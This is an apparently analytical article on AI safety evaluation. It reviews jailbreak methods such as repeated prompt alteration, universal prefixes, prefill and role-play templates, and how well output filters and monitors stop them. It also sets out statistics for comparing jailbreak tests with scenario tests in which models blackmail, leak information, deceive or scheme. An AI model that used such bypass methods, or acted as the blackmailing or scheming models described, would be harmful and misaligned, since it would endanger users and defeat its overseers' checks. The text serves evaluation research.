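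The success rate grows slowly because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. A request with even a 1% chance of success per attempt will almost certainly succeed within 392 attempts. But suppose half of the requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have a 0.01% chance. After 100 attempts, nearly all of the easy requests and 1% of the hard ones have succeeded, for a total of about 50%. After 10,000 attempts, 63% of the hard ones have succeeded, bringing the total to about 82%. With many levels of difficulty, the average success rate can look like a power law.

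The pattern may not continue indefinitely. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) modelled both the number of altered prompts and the number of answers sampled from each, and found that the exponent drifts as attempts increase. He used small open models, so the result may not hold for Claude, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from ten thousand attempts to ten million.

Fuzzing also works well with a universal prefix. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a long prefix of examples in which a model complies with harmful requests had a success rate of only 6.3% by itself. Best-of-N alone needed 6,000 attempts to reach 74.2%, but with the prefix it reached that rate in about 220 attempts, and 89.2% by the end.

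### What a successful attack shows

A jailbreak shows that a model can be made to comply with a request, but it gives little evidence of how the model usually responds. When Hughes and colleagues sent each HarmBench request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, in plain text, the model complied with 0.6% of them. The 78.0% in the table is the share it complied with after up to 10,000 altered attempts at each request, and very few users would make even a hundred.

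Estimating how often ordinary users encounter policy-violating answers requires a different method. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the last answer in each with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and automatically labelled the new answers. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy and that 0.07% would contain disallowed sexual content. These figures don't measure whether a skilled attacker could get the same model to help with a cyberattack.

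A successful attack is even weaker evidence of what the model would do unasked. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues tried to make models print exact harmful sentences, and succeeded for 88% of the sentences with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2. If a search can force a model to print a sentence chosen in advance, the output is poor evidence that the model has any inclination towards its content.

Security researchers would reply that averages don't matter much, because a determined attacker needs only one success. This is true of some harms. Once someone has obtained instructions for a weapon, it doesn't matter that the same prompt would usually fail if sent again.

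The reply is weaker when the harm takes many steps. An agent breaking into a network has to keep complying through hundreds of tool calls, so one lucky answer is of little use. Davies leads the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which attacks models to test their safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), he therefore distinguishes a one-off toxic answer from a universal jailbreak, which he describes as a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information over many interactions.

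OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that reach certain risk thresholds, so someone who needs thousands of attempts could lose access before one succeeds. A published success rate at 10,000 attempts usually doesn't account for this risk. But no company can ban someone from running an open-weight model on their own computer, and Davies reports that such models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

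### Universal jailbreaks in 2026

The best-defended models have become much harder to break. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours. Effort also varied with the attacker's goal, as jailbreaks for biological misuse took around 5 hours to develop while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies attributes the progress to engineering investment. Even so, the government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, acknowledges that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

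OpenAI supplements GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals with separate filters. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer while another system checks it. A separate monitor scans the conversation and blocks high-risk responses. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. An attacker who finds an optimised string that makes the model comply must now also get the answer past these systems.

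OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the filters' blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak, so the attack had not made the model less capable. With safeguards on, it solved 10.0%. After further changes it solved none, but that result is for an attack OpenAI already knew about.

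Outside testers had more success. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI says that it worked to reproduce and fix each one before launch, and that the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

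FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, reported a very different result for the same model later that month. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones per model. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The search found 448 universal attacks on Grok 4.5, at roughly $58 each, and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at roughly $278 each. It found none on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, which puts the cost of breaking them this way above $14,200.

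These results for GPT-5.6 are compatible. The institute's experts could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and its verdicts as they worked, which real attackers can't. FAR.AI used only known techniques, and ran its tests after OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks found before launch. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol withstands the attacks that are easiest to copy, but the institute's work shows that skilled people with inside information could still find new ones. Attackers who lack both the skill and the information may use Grok instead.

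If the work can be automated, the expert effort needed now may also be a poor guide to the effort needed later. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how the AI Security Institute's red team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot that had refused to give instructions for making anthrax, until the chatbot complied. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

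Counting universal jailbreaks also treats very different discoveries as equal. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The scale gives scores from 0 to 3 for the capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies, and how easy it is to deploy and to discover. Capability gain matters most, and a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero on that measure even if it works every time.

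## How to measure the overlap between two tests

To measure the overlap between two tests, researchers need a single list of behaviours and a record of which ones each test exposed in the same model. Suppose the list contains 1,000 behaviours, such as blackmailing a colleague or explaining how to make a poison. Scenario-based tests expose 60 of them, jailbreak attacks expose 90, and 12 of these behaviours appear in both groups.

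| Invented example | Attacks find a failure | Attacks find none | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scenarios find a failure | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Scenarios find none | 78 | 862 | 940 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

### Counting shared failures

The percentage of overlap between two tests depends on which test's failures it is a percentage of. Attacks find 12 of the 60 scenario failures, or 20%, while scenarios find 12 of the 90 attack failures, or 13%. The difference can be much larger in real data. *EpiLens* (2026), a study of models that label epidemiology papers, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash five times on each of 122 papers. When labelling geography, Pro made a mistake at least once on 12 papers and Flash on 23, with 11 papers in common. Flash therefore made mistakes on 92% of the papers that Pro got wrong, but Pro made mistakes on only 48% of the papers that Flash got wrong.

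Jaccard overlap combines the two directions in one figure. It divides the failures that both tests found by the failures that at least one of them found:

J = |S ∩ A| / |S ∪ A| = 12 / 138 = 0.087,

where S and A are the failure sets from scenarios and attacks. The figure can reach 1 only if the sets are the same size. Here the maximum is 60/90, or 0.67, even if the attacks found every scenario failure.

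The measured overlap also depends on how finely the list divides behaviours. If a model leaks a file to a journalist in a scenario and to a stranger under attack, the tests share a failure when the list has one entry for leaking, but not when it has a separate entry for each recipient. A similar problem arises when comparing two models' classification errors. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports both Jaccard overlap and how often the models chose the same wrong label when both were wrong.

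Union coverage is the share of the list on which at least one test finds a failure, here 138 out of 1,000, or 13.8%. Marginal gain is the number of failures that a further test adds. Running the attacks after the scenarios adds 78 failures, while running the scenarios after the attacks adds 48. Marginal gain is more useful than Jaccard overlap for a developer deciding whether to run a second test. If the scenarios had found only three failures, all missed by the attacks, the Jaccard overlap would be zero, but the scenarios' marginal gain would be only three.

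Some of this gain might come simply from more testing. A behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs and a 99% chance in 100 runs. If the tester ran each scenario 20 times before trying attacks, another 80 runs of each scenario might also have revealed some of the 78 new failures. A fair comparison would therefore use the same extra budget for more scenario runs.

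### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two unrelated tests will usually share some failures by chance. If the attacks exposed 90 of the 1,000 behaviours at random, they would hit an average of

60 × 90 / 1,000 = 5.4

of the 60 scenario failures. The actual overlap of 12 is more than twice that, and unrelated tests would share 12 or more less than 1% of the time. In this example the tests mostly find different failures, but they also share more than chance would explain.

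Simply counting how often the tests agree would hide this. They give the same verdict on 874 behaviours, mostly because neither finds a failure, and two unrelated tests with these failure rates would agree on about 861. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives another example, in which two observers who are each right 95% of the time and err independently agree on 90.5% of items. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

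κ = (0.8740 − 0.8608) / (1 − 0.8608) = 0.095.

Researchers have used the same comparison with chance to study errors shared by different models. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) evaluated GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 common items. The models shared 159 errors that each made consistently, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Something about those items, or about how both models were trained, must have made the errors coincide.

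However, the overlap expected by chance depends on what else is on the list. Adding 1,000 behaviours that the model would never show under either test would cut the expected overlap to 2.7, making the same 12 shared failures look further above chance. The list should therefore contain only behaviours that both tests could realistically have exposed.

### Estimating the failures that neither test found

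The overlap can also be used to estimate how many failures both tests missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. In the invented example, the attacks rediscovered 20% of the scenario failures. If they found about 20% of all failures, then the 90 they found imply a total of 450. Chapman's version of the estimate, which corrects for small samples, gives

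N = (60 + 1)(90 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 = 426.

The tests found 138 of these, so about 288 would remain undiscovered. The uncertainty is large, with an approximate 95% interval of 240 to 610 for the total.

Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from official records. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists the method's assumptions for two databases. The population must be fixed, researchers must be able to match cases reliably, the databases must be independent, and every case must have the same probability of appearing in each database. To satisfy the first two assumptions when testing a model, researchers must use the same version throughout and decide in advance when two failures count as the same behaviour. Independence and equal probability are much harder to satisfy.

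If the failures one test finds are also easier for the other to find, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. With 24 shared failures instead of 12, the estimate falls to 221. If the tests tend to find different failures, the estimate is too high. With only four shared failures, it rises to 1,109, more than the number of behaviours on the list. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reports a suspected bias towards low estimates in hospital data, because the doctors who record a diagnosis often report it to the other registers too.

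Some behaviours may be easy to elicit by any method, which would increase the overlap between scenarios and attacks. But attacks that try to make a model comply with harmful requests can't find unprompted blackmail, which would reduce the overlap. These biases might cancel out, but nobody could tell from the two tests alone. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* explains that researchers with only two data sources cannot test whether the sources are independent. A third method, such as having people look for failures by hand, would help check for this.

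But a third test wouldn't reveal failures that none of the methods can reach. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies a related estimator to changes in prompts, says its estimates cover only what its own sampling process has not yet drawn. Similarly, the figure of 426 is a rough guess at what more testing of the same kinds might find, not a count of everything wrong with the model.

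### Why a correlation between models is not overlap

Published studies often compare tests by correlating the scores of many models. This doesn't directly measure whether the tests find the same failures, because a total score doesn't show which behaviours produced it.

Two tests can rank models identically whether they share many failures or, as in the earlier example of three models, none. Suppose scenarios find 30, 60 and 120 failures in three models, and attacks find 45, 90 and 180. The rank correlation is 1 regardless of how many failures the tests share. The Jaccard overlap in each model can range from zero, if the attacks found none of the scenario failures, to 0.67, if they found all of them.

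Scores on the two tests might be correlated only because some developers spend more on every kind of safety. With few models, a correlation may also be due to chance. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, but it was +0.02 when they included 18.

Researchers can learn more by looking at individual items. Desai and colleagues predicted whether a model would pass an item by giving each model a score for an underlying trait and each item a difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions based on one shared trait with predictions based on a separate trait for each benchmark. Separate traits were most needed for pairs that combined a refusal benchmark with one for over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. This method can show that a single trait doesn't explain two sets of results well, but it doesn't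 measure how many failures the tests share, because the two benchmarks contain different items.

### How unreliable scores limit a correlation

Noise in the scores makes related tests look less related. A test's reliability is the correlation between its scores and those from an equivalent repeat of the test. If r is the correlation that two tests would have without any noise, then

observed correlation ≈ r × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

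Wang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.70 between two halves of their blackmail and leaking test. If we take that as the test's reliability and assume 0.97 for a very reliable second test, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.82. However, half a test is usually noisier than the whole. If 0.70 is the uncorrected correlation between halves, the standard adjustment raises the full test's reliability to 0.82 and the maximum observed correlation to 0.89.

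A test's scores can be noisy even when its judges agree, so agreement between judges is a poor measure of reliability. When Wang and colleagues used a different grader for the same blackmail and leaking test, the models' new scores correlated at 0.97 with the originals. But regrading doesn't measure how much the scores would change if the models were given the same scenarios again, or different ones.

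Noise probably doesn't fully explain the low correlations between scenarios and tests of harmful compliance. Wang and colleagues' adjusted correlation between AgentHarm and the blackmail scenarios was 0.13. If AgentHarm had a reliability of 0.97, correcting for noise would raise this only to about 0.16. Its reliability could be lower, and an estimate from 19 models is imprecise, but the scores would have to be very unreliable to reduce a strong correlation to 0.13.

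### Separating the behaviour from the method

Even an accurate correlation between two tests doesn't show whether it comes from the behaviour they measure or the methods they use. To find out, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring every trait by every method. Researchers then arrange the correlations in a table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix, according to whether each pair of measurements shares a trait, a method, both or neither.

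With harmful compliance and unprompted harmful action as the traits, and scenarios and attacks as the methods, there are four tests and six pairs.

| What a pair has in common | Pairs of tests |
|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Compliance in scenarios and under attack; unprompted harm in scenarios and under attack |
| Method only | Compliance and unprompted harm in scenarios; compliance and unprompted harm under attack |
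| Neither | Compliance in scenarios and unprompted harm under attack; unprompted harm in scenarios and compliance under attack |

If the tests mainly measure behaviour, correlations in the first row should be high and clearly exceed those in the other two rows. If method matters more, the second row should have the highest correlations. Both explanations predict a low correlation for the last pair in the table, which is the usual comparison of a blackmail scenario with a jailbreak benchmark.

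Desai and colleagues couldn't fill a complete matrix because existing benchmarks don't combine concepts and methods systematically. They came closest with benchmarks of social bias. They found that gender-bias scores from different benchmarks agreed less than gender-bias and race-bias scores from the same benchmark. The reverse should be true if the benchmarks mainly measured the kind of bias they were meant to.

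They also found that using a judge model could make benchmarks rank models similarly. When they classified scoring formats only by whether a language model did the judging, a shared format strongly predicted similar rankings (coefficient 0.526), while a shared concept did not (−0.058). Scenario tests and jailbreak tests often both use judge models, so a correlation between them may come partly from the shared scoring method.

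### When success rates can be compared

Failure sets depend on the same choices as success rates. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing success rates makes sense only if the rates estimate comparable quantities ("conceptual coherence") and measure them accurately ("measurement validity").

To define the quantity they are measuring, testers need to say what counts as a harmful response, which harmful goals they care about, what resources and information the attacker has, and how they combine repeated attempts. One comparison set a method that sampled 392 responses per request against a string search that sampled only one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to judging a new drug by two-year survival and an old one by three-year survival. They suggest a fairer test that would also give the string search 392 chances, using strings it had produced along the way.

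Accuracy depends on the requests as well as the judge. One collection included ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation and two clearly acceptable. Two judges also often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method.

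To compare the two tests on these terms, a tester could allow each 20 attempts per behaviour, apply the same written definition of harm to both, and count a failure if any attempt meets it. People would still need to check the judge's verdicts. In the invented example, if the judge had wrongly flagged the same ten behaviours in both tests, only two of the 12 shared failures would be real.

### What finding no failures proves

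A test that finds nothing still limits how common failures can be. If failures occur with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the bound to Zou and colleagues' AdvBench. Finding no harmful answers to its 520 requests would put the rate of such answers below 0.57%. That may be reassuring for minor harms but isn't for catastrophic ones.

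Clean results become less informative as failures become rarer. Kaur compares a model that fails at some rate with a safer one that fails half as often. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 requests multiplies the odds that the tested model is the safer one by about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies those odds by only 1.3. Multiplying them by ten would require a clean result on about 4,600 requests at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, and on about 46,000 at rates of 0.01% and 0.005%.

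These calculations assume independent trials, but test items often resemble one another. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If 520 requests came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 153 independent requests, and the upper bound would rise to roughly 2%. Similarly, twenty runs of one blackmail scenario provide less evidence about whether a model will blackmail than twenty independent tests would.

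Kaur argues that when an attacker chooses each prompt in light of the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. But a single campaign can provide strong evidence if it is much more likely to succeed against unsafe models than safe ones. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If it would succeed against 85% of safe models too, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. A high success rate is therefore not enough to make an attack a good test. Testers need to try it on a model known to have the flaw and on one known to lack it.

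No number of clean trials can put an upper limit on the failure rate for inputs that the test would never include. A model that passes 10,000 ordinary scenarios could still fail whenever someone adds an optimised string to the prompt.

The same bound applies to the overlap between tests. If the attacks had found none of the 60 scenario failures in the invented example, they might still be able to find up to about 5% of such failures. A safer model might have only ten scenario failures. If the attacks found none of those ten, the result would be compatible with a true share of up to 26%, so an observed overlap of zero would be weak evidence that the two tests find different failures.

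## Comparisons across many models

If a single disposition makes a model both behave well in scenarios and resist jailbreaks, models that do well on one kind of test should tend to do well on the other. Two studies from 2026 looked for this pattern by giving many models the same tests, and their results seem to disagree. One found that scores on 37 kinds of behaviour mostly rise and fall together, while the other found almost no relation between carrying out harmful tasks and blackmailing people.

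### A general factor

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming (covertly pursuing goals of one's own). People wrote some of the scenarios by hand and produced others with help from the tools Bloom and Petri. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, using a list of what the model should and shouldn't do.

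The researchers analysed the scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. They first scaled the scores so that each behaviour had a variance of 1, giving a total variance of 37. The first component accounted for 22.28 of this total, or 60.2%, and the second for only 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component would exceed 5.34 only 5% of the time. Pairs of behaviours had an average correlation of 0.54. Petrova and Burden compare this to the *g* factor in psychology, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

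A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the component. The squared loading is the share of that behaviour's variation that the component accounts for, and this share differs greatly between behaviours.

| Behaviour | Loading | Share accounted for |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strategic deception | 0.963 | 93% |
| Resisting gradually escalating requests | 0.904 | 82% |
| General adversarial robustness | 0.800 | 64% |
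| Scheming | 0.777 | 60% |
| Handling prefill attacks | 0.493 | 24% |
| Obeying the right instructions when they conflict | 0.428 | 18% |
| Self-preservation | −0.113 | 1% |

Prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, have a low loading on the general factor. A behaviour can have a low loading simply because every model does well on it, but average scores on prefill attacks ranged from 1.80 to 4.76. The models therefore differed a lot, in ways that the general factor mostly fails to predict.

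Petrova and Burden suggest that the negative loading for self-preservation reflects a tension between holding on to goals and accepting shutdown, but a correlation of −0.11 across 24 models is indistinguishable from zero. Their example scenario for this behaviour is a question about whether the model would want its kill switch removed, so it tests the model's stated opinion rather than what it would do to avoid replacement.

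Fourteen of the 24 models, including the top three, had their lowest score in the robustness category. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, averaged 4.88 on safety and 4.03 on robustness. A general factor could still exist, because it depends on how scores vary together across models, not on their level. If every student scored ten points lower in physics than in maths, physics would be everyone's worst subject, but the same students would come top in both. The level still matters to developers because the top-ranked model can still be fairly easy to attack.

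The general factor is less certain than the 60.2% figure makes it look. The study has fewer models than behaviours, and Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor structure might not be stable in a larger sample.

### Harmful tasks, jailbreaks and blackmail

Wang and colleagues tested the behaviours separately. They ran all 44 basic AgentHarm tasks, then gave the models 50 forbidden requests in each of three jailbreak templates. One template asks the model to play a role, another tells it not to use refusal language, and the third tells it to begin with a compliant phrase. In a third test, they recorded 100 decisions per model in fictional scenarios, based on the original agentic misalignment study, where the model could blackmail someone or leak information.

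The researchers ranked the models on each test and removed the part of each ranking that two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, could predict. They then correlated what was left.

| AgentHarm safety compared with | Adjusted correlation | 95% interval | Models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety under the jailbreak templates | +0.72 | +0.17 to +0.97 | 19 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaking | +0.13 | −0.39 to +0.59 | 19 |

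The intervals come from resampling developers rather than individual models, since models from the same developer are likely to resemble one another. They are so wide that the second correlation could be moderately strong. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 18 models they had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. A true correlation of 0.62 would have given them an 80% chance.

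The blackmail and leaking test was also the least consistent. Its blackmail half and its leaking half correlated at 0.54, or 0.70 after the standard correction for test length. As explained earlier, this much noise limits the test's correlations with other tests to about 0.82. The moderate correlation between the halves could also mean that blackmail and leaking are partly separate behaviours. If so, models don't have a single tendency to do unprompted harm that a jailbreak score could predict.

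The stronger correlation has problems too. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score. Across every possible pair of scores for them, the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, but giving both a safety score of 0.90 widened the interval to between −0.22 and +0.90. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored safest of the 18 models in the main comparison, which may partly be because it wasn't capable of completing the tasks. Counting refusals instead barely changed the correlation with jailbreak safety, but Wang and colleagues don't report how this affected the correlation with blackmail.

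### The missing correlation

Neither figure compares the blackmail scenarios with the jailbreak templates directly, and Wang and colleagues don't report that correlation. It can't be worked out from the two they do report. If AgentHarm correlates at *a* with one test and *b* with the other, the correlation between those two tests can be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If AgentHarm scores have a correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak resistance and 0.13 with blackmail, the correlation between jailbreak resistance and blackmail could be anywhere from −0.59 to +0.78. The low correlation between AgentHarm and blackmail is therefore weak evidence about whether models that resist jailbreaks also avoid blackmail.

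The scores for each model needed to calculate the missing correlation between the two tests probably exist. Wang and colleagues describe a supplement with logs and scripts that reproduce their analysis without running the models again. They also extended both tests to newer models, with usable results for 40 models on blackmail and leaking and 41 on jailbreaks. Because GPT-4o graded both tests, anyone who calculates the correlation should repeat the calculation with scores from a different grader.

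The closest published figure is for plainly harmful prompts given without a jailbreak attack. After adjustment for knowledge, models that avoided blackmail and leaking were somewhat more likely to refuse these prompts (0.47, *n* = 18, *p* = 0.052). But every model refused at least 83% of them, so refusal rates varied little between models.

A few individual scores also suggest a connection. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and scored 0.09 out of 1 for jailbreak safety. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19 for avoiding blackmail and leaking, and 0.37 for jailbreak safety. Wang and colleagues mention these models as extreme cases, so they may not be typical.

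### Low agreement among agent benchmarks

Another comparison found no overall agreement between safety tests for agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on AgentHarm and three other benchmarks. Two of these, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test whether an agent follows instructions an attacker planted in the material it processes. The third, ODCV-Bench, puts agents under pressure to meet performance targets and records whether they break ethical or legal constraints, sometimes when no instruction requires it. None of the four benchmarks uses optimised strings to make models comply with harmful requests.

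The four rankings agreed slightly less than chance would predict, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 (*p* = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. Results for five of the models show how much the rates varied. Higher rates are less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
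| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmarks measure independent kinds of safety. However, some of the disagreement may come from benchmarks that could not distinguish between the models. Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, and Llama 4 Maverick, the only one with a high score, was excluded from the calculation of W because it had no AgentHarm result. Most AgentHarm scores were also too low to rank reliably. For example, GPT-5.4's interval (0.01 to 0.13) overlaps with that of Qwen 3.5 35B (0.08 to 0.29), which ranks eight places lower.

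The AgentDojo results are harder to explain. Planted instructions always worked against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in AgentDojo and never worked against them in InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test the same weakness. Li and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is real because models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's different settings. The similar rankings don't rule out a systematic scoring error, which would be just as consistent across settings.

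AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench are the most relevant pair here because AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests, while ODCV-Bench measures harm that often goes beyond anything the model was told to do. For the 11 models with both scores, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.30. The correlation falls to about 0.06 without Grok 4.20, which did worst on both tests, so one very unsafe model can make two tests look related. The lower figure is close to the 0.13 that Wang and colleagues found for AgentHarm and blackmail, but it is no more precise.

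### Capability

More capable models might do better on many safety tests because they understand the situation better. In Petrova and Burden's study, the general factor correlated at 0.72 with a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI, among the 19 models that had a score. Capability could therefore account for about half of the variation in the factor (0.72² = 0.52). Wang and colleagues removed the effect of knowledge before calculating their correlations, but Petrova and Burden did not, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable.

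A rough adjustment brings them closer together. If two behaviours are related only through the general factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. That gives 0.62 for scheming and general robustness, and 0.38 for scheming and prefill attacks. The correlation that remains after removing capability, *c*, is

r(xy, without c) = (r(xy) − r(xc) × r(yc)) / √((1 − r(xc)²)(1 − r(yc)²)).

If capability also affects each behaviour only through the general factor, these correlations fall to about 0.44 and 0.24. Both are within the interval of −0.39 to +0.59 that Wang and colleagues found for AgentHarm and blackmail. The two studies are therefore statistically compatible, although they measure different behaviours and the assumptions behind this comparison are crude.

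More capable models have not always been safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared safety tests with general capability across dozens of models. Scores on about half of the tests largely tracked capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress in safety. On jailbreak tests, however, more capable models tended to do slightly worse. The same was true of MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures power-seeking and harmful conduct.

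| Study and models | Capability and jailbreak safety | Capability and good conduct in scenarios |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ren and colleagues, 26 chat models | −0.28 to −0.43 | about −0.50 (MACHIAVELLI) |
| Wang and colleagues, 21 models from 2024–25 | +0.08 | −0.44 |
| Wang and colleagues, 40 or 41 models | +0.34 | −0.16 |

Both columns become more positive further down, perhaps because developers have since put more safety training into their most capable models. But the two studies used different tests, and the changes within Wang and colleagues' study are small enough to be due to chance.

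A shared cause can make two safety measures correlate positively even when it worsens both. If capability correlates at −0.43 with jailbreak resistance and at −0.50 with good conduct, the two safety measures would correlate at about +0.21 with no other connection between them. Researchers who do not measure capability could mistake this for a common disposition towards safety.

### Shared judges and persistent users

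Petrova and Burden used one judge, Claude Opus 4.5, for all 37 behaviours. If a model's general style led the judge to score it more favourably on every behaviour, the behaviours would look more closely related than they are.

The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with people's scores on 50 transcripts, but the judge and the human raters often disagreed about which mistakes each model had made. When they marked mistakes from a list, their agreement was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the F1 score, which penalises both missed mistakes and false alarms). The scores may therefore reflect an overall impression. Judges from OpenAI and Google gave similar relative scores, so favouritism towards Claude models is unlikely to be the explanation, but all the judges could prefer the same style.

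But a shared judge doesn't always produce a strong correlation. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI models to grade both AgentHarm and the blackmail scenarios, and found a correlation of only 0.13 between the two.

The scenarios may have more in common than their categories suggest. In one of Petrova and Burden's examples, a user with depression wants encouragement to leave a stable job and become a day trader. In another, a startup founder cites his credentials to get help with a misleading pitch. In a third, questions about passwords gradually become a request for help taking over someone else's account. The first two belong to the honesty category and the third to non-manipulation, but in all three a user keeps pushing for something the model shouldn't provide. The definitions of many other behaviours also refer to refusing or resisting.

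The general factor may therefore largely measure whether a model can resist a persistent user. If so, it is more about harmful compliance than unprompted harmful action, and the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety could reflect the same ability. A model could then resist its users well and still blackmail an executive whom nobody had suggested as a target. Petrova and Burden have released their scenarios, so other researchers could test this by repeating the analysis separately for scenarios in which someone asks for harm and those in which nobody does.

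### Developers who invest in everything

A company that spends heavily on safety probably trains its models to resist jailbreaks, tell the truth and accept correction. Its models would do well on all three even if each required separate training. Petrova and Burden say that their results can't distinguish this possibility from a genuine common trait.

The effect doesn't need to be extreme. Suppose half of the models come from careful developers and half from careless ones, and two behaviours are unrelated within each group. If the groups differ by *d* standard deviations on both behaviours, the correlation across all the models is

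(d²/4) / (1 + d²/4).

A gap of 2.2 standard deviations gives a correlation of about 0.55, close to the average of 0.54 in Petrova and Burden's data. Despite the correlation, training one of these behaviours would not improve the other.

Wang and colleagues compared 33 models from seven developers. After adjusting for knowledge, they found that the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in blackmail and leaking scores and 57% of the variation in jailbreak scores. These figures may not hold for other models or developers.

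The patterns within each developer's range are more revealing. At Anthropic and OpenAI, more knowledgeable models did better on both tests. Among five Qwen models, knowledge correlated at −0.90 with avoiding blackmail and leaking but at +0.80 with jailbreak safety. By the same arithmetic as before, those models' scores on the two tests must correlate at −0.46 or lower, so the ones that resisted jailbreaks better generally blackmailed or leaked more. For four Mistral models, the equivalent figures imply a correlation of +0.40. Groups this small can easily produce strong correlations by chance, but at least among these Qwen models, the two kinds of safety moved in opposite directions.

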